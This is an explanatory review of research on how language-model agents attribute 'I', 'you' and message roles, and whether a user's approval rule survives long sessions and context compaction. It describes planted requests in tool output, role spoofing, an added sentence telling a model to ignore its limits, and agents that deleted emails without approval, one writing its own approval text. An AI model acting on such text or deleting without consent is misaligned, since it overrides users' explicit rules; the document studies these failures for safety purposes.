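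In the English paper, Oğuz and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models interpreted "I" so much better in English than in Turkish. The models had probably seen far less Turkish in training. Turkish also lets speakers leave out the pronoun, and the test sentences did so, so only the verb ending showed that the clause was in the first person. The two tests differ in too many ways to tell how much each reason contributes.

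### When "I believe" fails for another reason

A model can answer a question containing "I" incorrectly without mistaking who "I" is. Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. When the user introduced a belief with "I believe that", models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge it if it was false than if it was true. When the belief was attributed to Mary instead of the user, accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

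Models probably do badly on users' false beliefs because they check whether the belief is true, rather than because they misread "I". The word refers to the user whether or not the belief is true, so a model that misread it should do badly on true beliefs as well. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. In 43% of the written reasoning they sampled, the model mainly checked whether X was true. When X was false, answers that followed such a check were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other answers.

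That correlation alone wouldn't prove much, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe" and similar verbs, telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. Accuracy also varied with the verb. With "I vaguely remember", the models scored 50 points higher on true claims than on false ones, but with "I seriously doubt" they scored 14 points lower. The models had answered a question about X when the user had asked about herself, which doesn't look like confusion about who is speaking.

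An agent could treat Ana's rule the same way. It might decide for itself that the newsletters aren't worth keeping and never consider whether she has told it to delete them.

### Choosing the pronoun and finding the addressee

Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, tested the reverse skill, choosing the right words for a given speaker. They showed seven models pictures of a boy and a girl at opposite ends of a table, each with objects nearby. The prompt said which child was speaking and which one wanted an object, and the model chose among four messages that combined "I prefer" or "you prefer" with "mine" or "yours". People got 93% right and the best model, Llama 4 Scout, got 85.7%. The three strongest models came close to the human score when the prompt told them to work out who was speaking, who had the preference and who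 owned the object. Solved examples without that advice helped only GPT-4o and made the other two worse. These models evidently could keep the two perspectives apart, but didn't do so reliably without explicit instructions.

When several people are present, it may be unclear whom a speaker means by "you", a difficulty that "I" does not raise. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are worse at recognising the addressee than at choosing a suitable reply, especially when nobody has named the addressee. On recordings of three-person conversations, GPT-4o identified the addressee 80.9% of the time, barely better than the 80.6% it would have got by always giving the most common answer.

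That last result comes from the literature review in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* by Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026). For their own experiment, they wrote conversations set in a virtual room with two people and an agent. At each turn, the model, as the agent, had to act on its interpretation by replying or staying silent. When the wording made the addressee clear, Qwen 3.6 acted correctly on 99.5% of turns and Mistral Small 3.2 on 98.6%. A third model, Nemotron 3, replied to 61.9% of the remarks that were clearly meant for the other person, including one that began "Fair enough, Robin".

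Other remarks could have been meant for either listener. On one set of these, Qwen was right 56% of the time and Mistral 70%, where guessing would give 50%. These scores are understandable, since the researchers deliberately kept clues out of the wording. They then added a line to the prompt giving the direction each speaker was facing. Accuracy rose to 99.5% and 96.5% when the speaker faced the addressee, but fell to 9.2% and 11.7% when the speaker faced the other listener. Warning Qwen that the direction might mislead helped only a little. These are fairly small models, but the result suggests that a harness could make models much more accurate by stating who is addressing whom, and much less accurate if it gets this wrong.

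In long conversations, an agent must also store each statement with the right speaker. *GroupMemBench* (2026) tested agents' memory systems on group conversations and found systematic gaps in the leading ones. An agent whose user changes from Ana to Ben at five o'clock needs a record of who said what.

### When the model is one of the parties

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing "I" in a model's own conversation, in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*. They mostly study what happens inside open-weight models, but two of their tests need only the models' answers. In the simpler one, they put the same neutral text into a conversation as the model's own message, as the user's or as a system message, and asked the model who had written it. Only 7 of 25 models claimed their own messages at least ten percentage points more often than anyone else's, which was the criterion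 for recognising them.

The other test is a game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. A message reads something like "I'll be the setter. I've picked my number." If that message carries the model's own role tag, the model is the setter and should say "Go ahead". If it carries the user's tag, the model should guess. Nobody asks the model who wrote the message or who "I" is, but it has to work out both to choose the right move.

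Li and colleagues tried this on six models that had met their criterion. In trial rounds of eight games, four of the six always took the right role. The other two, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, acted as the setter in seven or eight of the eight games even when the user had claimed that role. They may have taken the user's "I" to mean themselves, which in Ana's session would be a wrong referent, or they may have mistaken the user's message for their own, which would be a misattribution. They may also just have tended to say "Go ahead". The game can't distinguish between these explanations.

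Both models had also done poorly when asked directly who wrote a message. This may not explain their errors, because a model can evidently answer such questions badly and still act correctly. GLM-5.3-Flash identified fewer than half of its own messages as its own when asked, but took the right role in every trial game.

Models seem to identify who supplied a word less accurately after a delay. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families a series of word pairs. For some pairs, the user supplied the second word and the model had to repeat it. For others, the model generated the second word. When asked immediately who had supplied the word, the models correctly identified all of their own words. When asked only after the whole list, and without feedback, they correctly identified 38%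 of their own words and 76% of the user's.

These figures average 57%, not far above guessing. They differ partly because the models tend to answer "the user" when in doubt. In 376 of 400 runs, one version of Gemma 3 credited all its own words to the user. For Ana this is the dangerous error, because an agent that made it would treat its own "go ahead" as hers. But these tests of single words are weak evidence about permissions. The models had repeated the user's words in their replies, mixing them with their own, whereas a sentence that gives permission usually has more context to show whose it is.

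*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) examines whether models act on information about "you" in a text. In its game, characters move objects between containers and enter and leave a room, and the model plays the character called "you". In some rounds, "you" leave while others stay, and must later name what is in a box. Since someone may have changed the contents, the right move is to ask a teammate, even though this means giving up half a point.

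Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act at once, none did notably better than chance at telling whether they needed to ask. The best were almost perfect if they could reason in writing first. The models probably didn't misread "you", because even without reasoning, the newest ones matched people on rounds about what a teammate knew, and those stories use "you" in the same way. But without reasoning, they failed to infer "I may not know what is in the box" from "you left the room".

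### What a test of Ana's rule would need

Stephen and Adam appear in only half a dozen lines of text, and nothing happens if the model confuses them. Even Ryan, whose name the model takes, is a character with a backstory. In Ana's session, the agent is itself one of the parties, and the others keep talking for hours, with several of them calling themselves "I". The English test also asks directly whom the last sentence is about, while nothing prompts an agent to ask who "I" is just before it calls the delete tool. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the test and never consider the question when working as an agent.

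The tests also can't show drift, because none of them checks how a model interprets "I" both early and late in the same session. To detect drift in Ana's case, researchers would have to give many agents her rule, have the bank, a subagent and the agent itself each write something that sounds like permission, and record which messages lead to a deletion in the first hour and which in the sixth. Half the agents should get the rule with "Ana" and "the email agent" in place of the pronouns. If those agents deleted as much without her approval as the others, the pronouns would probably not be the cause.

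## How does a model tell whose words it is reading?

Knowing that "I" refers to the speaker is of little use to a model that doesn't know who is speaking. People rarely have to think about this, because a voice comes from a particular person in a particular place. In Ana's session, everything arrives in one stream, and the model's two main kinds of clue to who wrote each part are the role tag around the text and how the text sounds. A short command sounds like a user, a block of field names and values sounds like a tool, and "The user wants the newsletters gone, so I should list them first" sounds like a model's reasoning.

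The wording of a message and its role tag usually indicate the same author. Ana's rule sounds like a user's request and carries the user tag, so a model can identify its author from either one. The two clues conflict when an email from her bank contains a request, because the request sounds like a user's but appears in a tool result. They also conflict when the agent itself writes "go ahead and delete the rest". Whether the model attributes such words to Ana depends on which clue it weighs more heavily.

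### How a role probe works

A model's answer about who wrote a passage may not match how it treats the passage, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal states instead. For every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, which later steps of the computation use. Ye and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that each read one fact off those numbers, to estimate which of five roles a token has: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.

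In real conversations, text inside user tags nearly always sounds like a user. A probe trained on such conversations might learn to recognise questions and requests, and a high "user" score for the bank's email would then not show what the tag does. So Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text that belonged to no conversation and wrapped each passage in the tags of each role in turn. Because the versions of a passage differed only in their tags, the probe had to learn how the tags change the model's states. Position could also reveal the role, since in some models a reply always follows reasoning and starts later in the stream. The researchers added filler text to the other versions to remove that clue.

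The probe itself is simple. For a token whose state is the list of numbers h, it computes one score for each role r,

s_r = w_r · h + b_r

where training sets the weights w_r and the constant b_r. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(s_r) / Σ_q exp(s_q)

with the sum running over all the roles q. The "user score" of a passage is the average of P(user | h) over its tokens, leaving out the tags themselves. A user score of 85% is therefore the classifier's average confidence. It doesn't mean that the model recognised 85% of the tokens as the user's.

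### Wording outweighs the tag

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation in which a user and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b discussed growing tomatoes. They ran it with the correct tags, then with no tags, and then with all of it inside user tags.

| How the text sounds | Score measured | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the model's reasoning | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
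| Like the assistant's replies | assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Like the user's messages | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With correct tags, the probes worked on real dialogue, although their training included none. Removing the tags barely changed the scores, even though the probes had learned to detect only the effect of tags. Text that sounds like reasoning evidently changes the model's states in much the same way as a reasoning tag does. When the wording and the tag disagreed, the wording affected the scores far more than the tag did. Reasoning text placed entirely inside user tags scored only 2% as user text.

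Even a missing space can matter. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning begins directly after a marker, so if the first word is "The", it has no space before it. The model has separate tokens for "The" with and without a leading space, and the token without the space strongly raised the reasoning score by itself.

The researchers then tested four models on 200 conversations made up of real users' messages and each model's own replies. Inside the correct tags, the users' messages had user scores between 84% and almost 100%. Inside tool tags, their user scores were still 76% to 88%, and their tool scores never exceeded 20%. The wrong tag lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The models' own replies were even less affected, with assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues also found that this kind of confusion, which the probes can measure before the model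 writes anything, predicts whether a model will obey instructions planted in a text.

If these results hold for Ana's agent, its model may classify a request in the bank's email as something a user wrote. That is not quite the same as attributing it to Ana. "User" is a role, and Ana, Ben and the bank's staff all write like users, so even perfect role recognition would not distinguish Ana from Ben.

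The evidence comes from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Linear probes detect only what a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's states can pick out, so they may miss a record of the tag. The tag itself also remains in the stream, where the model can look it up again. A low tool score therefore doesn't prove that the model has no record of where the text came from.

### Early text looks like a system message

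For system messages, position outweighed the tag. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the untagged text at the start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The tagged system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it.

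These scores partly predicted the model's behavior. In 160 prompts where the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, the researchers used the ratio of system score to user score to predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this prediction reached 0.74, compared with 0.59 for one based on the number of tokens. The researchers tested the effect of position only on this model.

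If other models behave similarly, an operator who adds a rule halfway through Ana's session can't rely on the tag alone to make the model recognize the rule as the operator's. The model may also give some of the operator's authority to whatever text comes first, no matter who wrote it.

### Evidence that style is not everything

Newer work confirms that wording misleads models about whose words they are reading, but not that models rely on wording alone. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and asked whether the message containing a certain phrase was a tool result. In one version, the wording of the phrase suggested the wrong role. In the other, every message was random web text, so the wording gave no clue to the role, but the formatting suggested the wrong one. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong on the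 first version but failed on the second. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on the first than on the second. The results varied with the phrasing of the question, so the researchers don't claim that any model always uses the same mix of clues.

Models don't just use the role tag to tell who wrote a piece of text, although a very small network could do this by finding the last genuine message marker and reading the role next to it. Edelman and colleagues point out that the tags, formatting and wording in ordinary training conversations all indicate the same author. A model that relies on any of them will do well in training, so training doesn't push it towards the tag, the only clue that is always right.

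In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of instructions fixed and varied their position, role and label. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as different ways to capitalise the same field name, and used software to record which one each reply followed. When the last instruction was in the developer message, which is meant for the operator's rules, the two gpt-oss models followed it in about 88% of conflicts. When the same instruction was in a user message with a written label attributing it to the operator, they followed it in only 54% to 63%. The developer tag clearly had an effect that style can't explain. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that position alone makes text count as the operator's, although Ye and colleagues tested the system tag rather than the developer tag.

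The Qwen models behaved differently. When an operator's instruction in the opening system message conflicted with a later message, they usually followed the later message. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 14 models followed the operator's instruction 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. This may be partly because the system message also contains the tool descriptions. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages.

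These results measure whether a model follows an instruction, and a model can distinguish who wrote an instruction without following it. For example, in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of cases where it conflicted with the user's message, yet the model's internal states contained a readable signal about how the conflict would be resolved.

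Another result fits the view that differences in wording help models keep sources apart. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranking of two conflicting instructions more often when they were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 percentage points.

### Do models recognise their own writing?

An agent that knew its own style well might not mistake its own "go ahead" for Ana's, even if the tag had little effect. But most models in the authorship test described earlier did not reliably identify their own messages. *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes the task as attributing authorship with amnesia. The model can't remember writing a text, so it has to judge by patterns in the text.

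Studies disagree on whether models can recognize their own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models could distinguish their own output from that of people and other models to some extent, and another in which they chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on whether they had written a given text, and most fell below a baseline of 90% accuracy. A model could presumably reach that baseline by always saying no, if only one text in ten was its own. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than chance, and DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never named themselves.

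*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports one of the more favourable results. The chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in several kinds of task, while the base version, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, did poorly. Researchers also found a direction in the chat model's internal states that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text.

A model's answers may understate what it registers. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models were about the next token while reading different texts. Their measure was entropy,

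H = −Σ_v p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability the model gives to token v. Entropy is low when one continuation seems almost certain. Five models read each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had the lowest entropy when reading its own. Text inside the assistant tag also lowered entropy, whether or not the model had written it.

The effect grew with model size, from absent at about 2 billion parameters to clear at about 70 billion. G. and Lindsey also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The base model read its own text with no more certainty than other text. After training on example conversations, it read its own text with more certainty, but only inside the assistant tag. After further training on preferences between replies, the effect also appeared inside the user tag and with no tag at all. A model like this may register a sentence as its own even when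 a harness sends it back under Ana's role.

A model that registers that it didn't write a text won't necessarily say so when asked, because its answer seems to depend on something else. In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". The model could usually tell that somebody had supplied the opening. When the researchers replaced its stored states for the question with those for a question specifically about haggis, it stopped reporting the interference, apparently because the opening now matched what it had intended to write. The part of the replacement that affected its answer lay outside the states linked to surprise and certainty. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also finds that models compare a text with their earlier intentions.

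An agent might therefore have an internal sign that it wrote "go ahead and delete the rest" and still treat those words as permission. It is not known how either signal affects what an agent treats as permitted. G. and Lindsey used fairly old models and did not test them in agent sessions, where a model's own text alternates with emails, files and other tool output. The comparison with intentions may also fail after compaction, because the states that held the intention are gone.

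### Training models to keep the roles apart

Developers train models to follow the ranking of roles, but a model can do well at this without learning to tell the sources apart. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025). A system message told the model what to refuse, and an added sentence told it to ignore those limits. The ordinary model refused 100% of the time when the added sentence came from the user, who had no authority to lift the limits, and 74% of the time when it came from the system message, so the source made some difference. After security training, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, because the model had learned to reject the sentence whoever wrote it. An email agent with the same habit would not act on a "go ahead" from the bank, but it might also fail to act on one from Ana.

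Wang and colleagues then tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct the roles directly. In about 2,300 training examples, the user's text looked like a request but was the input for the task in the system message. One system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The right output was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the user's question.

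The model improved, but partly by taking shortcuts. When the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its output hardly changed, because it had learned which kinds of task usually appear as instructions. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but the model then started treating whatever came first as the instruction. In one test, putting a few harmless sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the real instruction cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Ye and colleagues later found the same reliance on position inside gpt-oss-20b.

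Their remedy changes the position number that a model assigns to each token. They left a gap of 256 or 512 in the numbering between the system message and the user's message, and kept the order within each. Every token then carries some evidence of its role, whereas a tag appears only at the edges of a message. With the first set of training data, Llama did better on three of four tests and slightly worse on the fourth. On one of the three, its score rose from 33% to 62%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. Training the model to pay more attention to the tags helped much less.

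*ASIDE* (2025) also marks every token as part of an instruction or as data, by changing the token's embedding, the list of numbers a model first uses to represent it. The system's designer has to decide which tokens are which, for example by treating all external files as data. This could help separate the bank's email from Ana's rule, but two labels can't show whether an instruction came from Ana or Ben.

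The newest results suggest that training a model to resist one misleading clue does little to help it resist another. Edelman and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5-27B, one on misleading wording and one on misleading formatting. Each scored 100% on new examples of the kind it was trained on. But the version trained on formatting got every example of misleading wording wrong, and the version trained on wording got at most 36% of the misleading formatting examples right, and none when the formatting resembled Qwen's own.

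The researchers built a tiny model to see what changes when a model is trained on messages whose words suggest the wrong role. At first, the model judged a message's role mainly by its words. After the training, it attended to the role labels instead, but failed to distinguish real labels from imitations.

Training for an unrelated purpose can also confuse a model about roles. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its training method sometimes produced a model that answered as if it were a character in the user's story. If the user described a quarrel with her sister, such a model might reply as the sister. A further round of training that favoured replies in the assistant's voice substantially reduced the problem. This confusion affects both "I" and "you", because the model has taken the place of a person in the text.

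### The right rule for "I" and the wrong speaker

The short stories in the English reading test made it clear who was narrating, but in Ana's session the model has to work out who is speaking before it can apply the rule for "I". Suppose the bank's email says "I no longer need the old statements, so please delete them." A model that mistakes Ana for the author will apply the rule correctly and conclude that Ana no longer needs them.

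The risk is different for different parts of her session.

| Words in the stream | Actual author | What the tag suggests | What the wording suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not delete any email until I tell you to." | Ana | a user | a user |
| "Please delete our earlier messages." | The bank | a tool | a user |
| "Go ahead and delete the rest." | The agent | the assistant | a user |
| A record that Ana clicked "yes" | The harness, reporting Ana's choice | a tool | a tool |
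| Ana's rule, restated in a summary | The agent's model | varies between harnesses | probably the assistant |

Ana's original rule is the safest, because both clues point to her. A model that goes by wording may mistake the bank's request or the agent's own remark for Ana's permission, and agents have taken their own words for the user's. A model could also miss the consent Ana gave by clicking, because neither clue points to her. The word "I" is most likely to be misread in the summary, which may repeat Ana's pronoun in a passage that sounds like the agent. These are predictions from the research on roles, not results from sessions like Ana's. The four-model test used conversations of only one or two turns.

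The way models process text also limits how their reading of "I" in Ana's rule could change during the day. In the usual kind of language model, a token's internal state depends only on the text up to that point. As long as the harness doesn't change the beginning of the record, the states for Ana's "I" are the same at four in the afternoon as they were at 9:05, regardless of later emails. Later steps may use those states differently, and compaction may replace the sentence. Each new message that sounds like Ana is also another chance for the model to attribute to her something she didn't write. An agent could therefore make more of these mistakes as the day goes on, even if it still takes "I" in her rule to mean the same person.

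## Does an approval requirement survive a long session?

Compaction and the text that piles up after Ana's rule can both weaken it between morning and afternoon. Several studies from 2026 measured these effects. Little of this work concerns pronouns, but it still helps with Ana's case because many of the rules tested contain no "I" or "you."

### While the rule stays in view

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a simulated debugging job. Each model first read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points or the word "however". The user then mostly told the model to continue, and after 5 to 25 turns asked for a long report, which software checked against all eight rules.

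Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, although it included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's rate of avoiding bullet points fell from 60% to 10%. The policy file was in the input throughout, and even the longest trials, at about 35,000 tokens, were well within these models' input limits.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. They cover four of the models, and most of the decay is in the rule against bullet points. Mistral also got worse at avoiding code blocks, but compliance with the other three prohibitions never fell below 87%. Some requirements failed too, since Qwen left out a required closing tag more than half the time at every depth. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials. Compliance with a rule can evidently decline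 while the rule is still in the model's context, but this depends on the model and on how strong a habit the rule has to overcome.

The decay has two likely causes. Gamage favours the first, that the rule gets less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. The second is that the model copies its own earlier replies, so one stray bullet point leads to more. The experiment can't fully separate the two. If copying matters, Ana's approvals could weaken her rule, because each batch she approves adds more delete calls to the record. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

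All eight rules were about formatting, and it is unknown whether rules about actions weaken at the same rate. The result is still useful here because a ban on bullet points involves no approver, so a change in who "I" refers to can't explain why it weakens. If Ana's rule also weakens with distance, that alone is not evidence of reference drift.

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "side constraint", tested rules placed much further from the question. They put a rule in the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then asked a model to choose between an answer that followed the rule and one that broke it. The model gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the kind of history, compared with 46% to 51% when the history contained no rule. When the rule came after a short summary, just before the question, the model complied at least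 93.5% of the time.

The distant rule raised compliance by less than two percentage points in two smaller models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-E4B, although both followed the rule more than 99% of the time when it came last. In a version where gpt-oss-120b could write freely and call tools, it complied 73.4% of the time with the distant rule and 27.8% of the time without the rule.

These results seem to conflict with *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), which tested seven models on nine rules of the kind a company might give an assistant, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. When the rule was in view, no model broke it in any of 189 episodes. A larger run with five of the models also found no violations.

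The difference probably has two causes. First, Chen's sessions were short, and the only check with a longer one used 5,900 tokens and one model, GLM-5.1. Second, the requests brought up the forbidden act directly. A request to email an outside lawyer reminds the model of a rule about outside email, while a request for a report doesn't remind it of a rule about bullet points. Ana's rule has this advantage too, because the agent can't delete an email without writing a delete call, which is what the rule covers. But her session is more like the 100,000-token histories, where a visible rule was much less reliable.

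### The inbox experiment

In February 2026, Summer Yue posted on X that she had told her agent, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, to "confirm before acting" and then watched it race through deleting her inbox. In a headline that day, Business Insider called her Meta's AI alignment director and quoted her as saying that she "had to RUN" to her Mac mini, presumably to stop the agent. Wang and colleagues, who cite both reports, write that the agent reportedly began deleting after her large inbox had triggered compaction. A compaction summary that either dropped or garbled her rule would explain this.

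Wang and colleagues then built a similar situation. They gave a gpt-oss-120b agent an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the public archive of the energy company Enron. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". From then on, a script played the user. It told the agent to keep going and how many emails it still had to list, but never approved a deletion. The harness did not block the delete tool.

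At 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced the record with a summary, which the same model wrote using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The script then sent a message such as "Continue." No agent had deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary omitted the rule.

The researchers also reran all the sessions from the same summaries, repeating the rule in the first message after compaction. Their counts give the following rates.

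| Condition after compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| The summary dropped the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| The summary kept the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| The user restated the rule, whatever the summary said | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The sample is effectively smaller than 100 continuations, because the researchers ran five from each of only 20 summaries. Five of those summaries kept the rule. No run went wrong before compaction, but there were only 20 runs. If one run in ten typically went wrong, all 20 would still go well about 12% of the time. The agent was also still reading through the inbox before compaction, so it had less reason to delete anything.

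The better comparison is between sessions with and without the rule restated, because both sets start from the same summaries and mailboxes. Restating the rule cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing rule probably explains more than half of those 30. But in 47 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule, the agent deleted nothing, perhaps because it still thought its job was to suggest deletions.

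The other 13 sessions are more relevant to "I" and "you", because the agent deleted emails just after the user repeated the rule. In one failure, the agent wrote text resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

An agent that asks for confirmation seems to know that the decision belongs to someone else, so the second case looks like an ignored rule. The first could be reference drift or misattribution. Some of the other agents may have treated "keep going" as the permission they were waiting for, especially if their summary listed deletion as the next step. They would then have identified the right person but misunderstood what that person had agreed to. Wang and colleagues don't sort the 13 sessions by cause, which would require the agents' reasoning as well as their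 tool calls.

### How often summaries keep a rule

When Codex compacts a session, it sends the whole record to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asks for a structured snapshot. Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as shortening long tool outputs. Tirmazi and colleagues explain that in all three, the next compaction starts from the previous summary, not from the original record. Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

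The prompts mostly cover the task. One from Anthropic's documentation, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, requests anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." OpenClaw's prompt also has a heading under which the model should list any constraints and preferences the user mentioned. The inbox experiment used OpenClaw's prompt, and 15 of 20 summaries left out the kind of rule Ana gave even though it belonged under that heading.

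To find out how general the problem is, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules, one at a time, into the first user message of long histories. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the summary still contained the rule. On average, only 17% of the rules survived, but the results varied widely.

| Method of compaction | Agent using tools | Long research task | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
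| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% average includes methods that had almost no chance of keeping the rule. Keeping only the last five turns, for example, removes the first message by design. The chat histories were also artificial, with about 128 separate conversations joined into one. A summarizer could reasonably drop a rule from the first conversation as no longer relevant, although the rule began with "For the rest of this session". By contrast, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every rule in the research histories, which were 220,000 tokens long, more than twice the length of the others. Much stronger models have come out since. Compaction can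 therefore preserve rules, but in these tests it rarely did so reliably.

Rules that people had written for their own purposes fared only a little better. Wang and colleagues collected 126 of them from issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with records of coding agents working on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules. However, when the researchers asked a model after compaction whether to follow or break each rule, it chose to follow the rule 80% to 86% of the time. Many of these rules probably require what a sensible programmer would do anyway. Ana's rule is different, because deleting the newsletters is the obvious way to finish the job for an agent that has forgotten the rule.

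As an agent's history grew, a smaller share of its rules survived summarization. At 10,000 tokens, as many as about 90% survived. The summaries barely got longer with the history. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for a 10,000-token history and 631 for a 100,000-token one. The summary of the longer history had to cover ten times as much material in almost the same space, which left less room for a short rule.

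The rule's position in the history also mattered. The same model and prompt kept 36% of the rules from the first user message of an agent's history, 57% of those from the middle and 80% of those from the most recent message. When the researchers halved the length of the history, the figure for the first message rose to 59%, while the figure for the last stayed almost the same. They attribute the pattern to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. People tend to give standing instructions before work begins, as Ana did, so those instructions are the most likely to be lost.

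Stating a rule several times helped, as did calling it important, but neither made it safe.

### What agents do once the rule is gone

Chen's episodes show more directly how losing a rule changes an agent's actions. In each one, the agent receives a rule, does routine work and then gets a request that it can't carry out without breaking the rule. After one compaction, the seven models broke the rule in 30% of episodes on average. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for GLM-5.1.

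Without any rule, the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so the 30% figure means that compaction removed much of the rule's effect, but not all of it. DeepSeek took it more often after compaction (59%) than with no rule (37%). Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden request look like an ordinary unfinished task. That may be right, but each rate comes from 27 episodes, so the gap is only six episodes.

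Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. These counts include sessions with text planted to disrupt the summary, but a recheck of 81 compaction episodes gave nearly the same result, 0% and 40%. The 38% is close to the 37% from the inbox sessions without the rule, but this is probably a coincidence because the models and rules were so different.

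A direct test with GLM-5.1 makes the cause clearer. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when it worked from a summary that left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero.

For the five rules that models have no other reason to follow, Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
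|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed immune to compaction, largely because it wrote good summaries for itself. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of episodes. The agent matters too, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Chen therefore goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. Still, if Ana's harness uses a cheaper model for its summaries, the safety of her rule depends on that model, however good the main one is.

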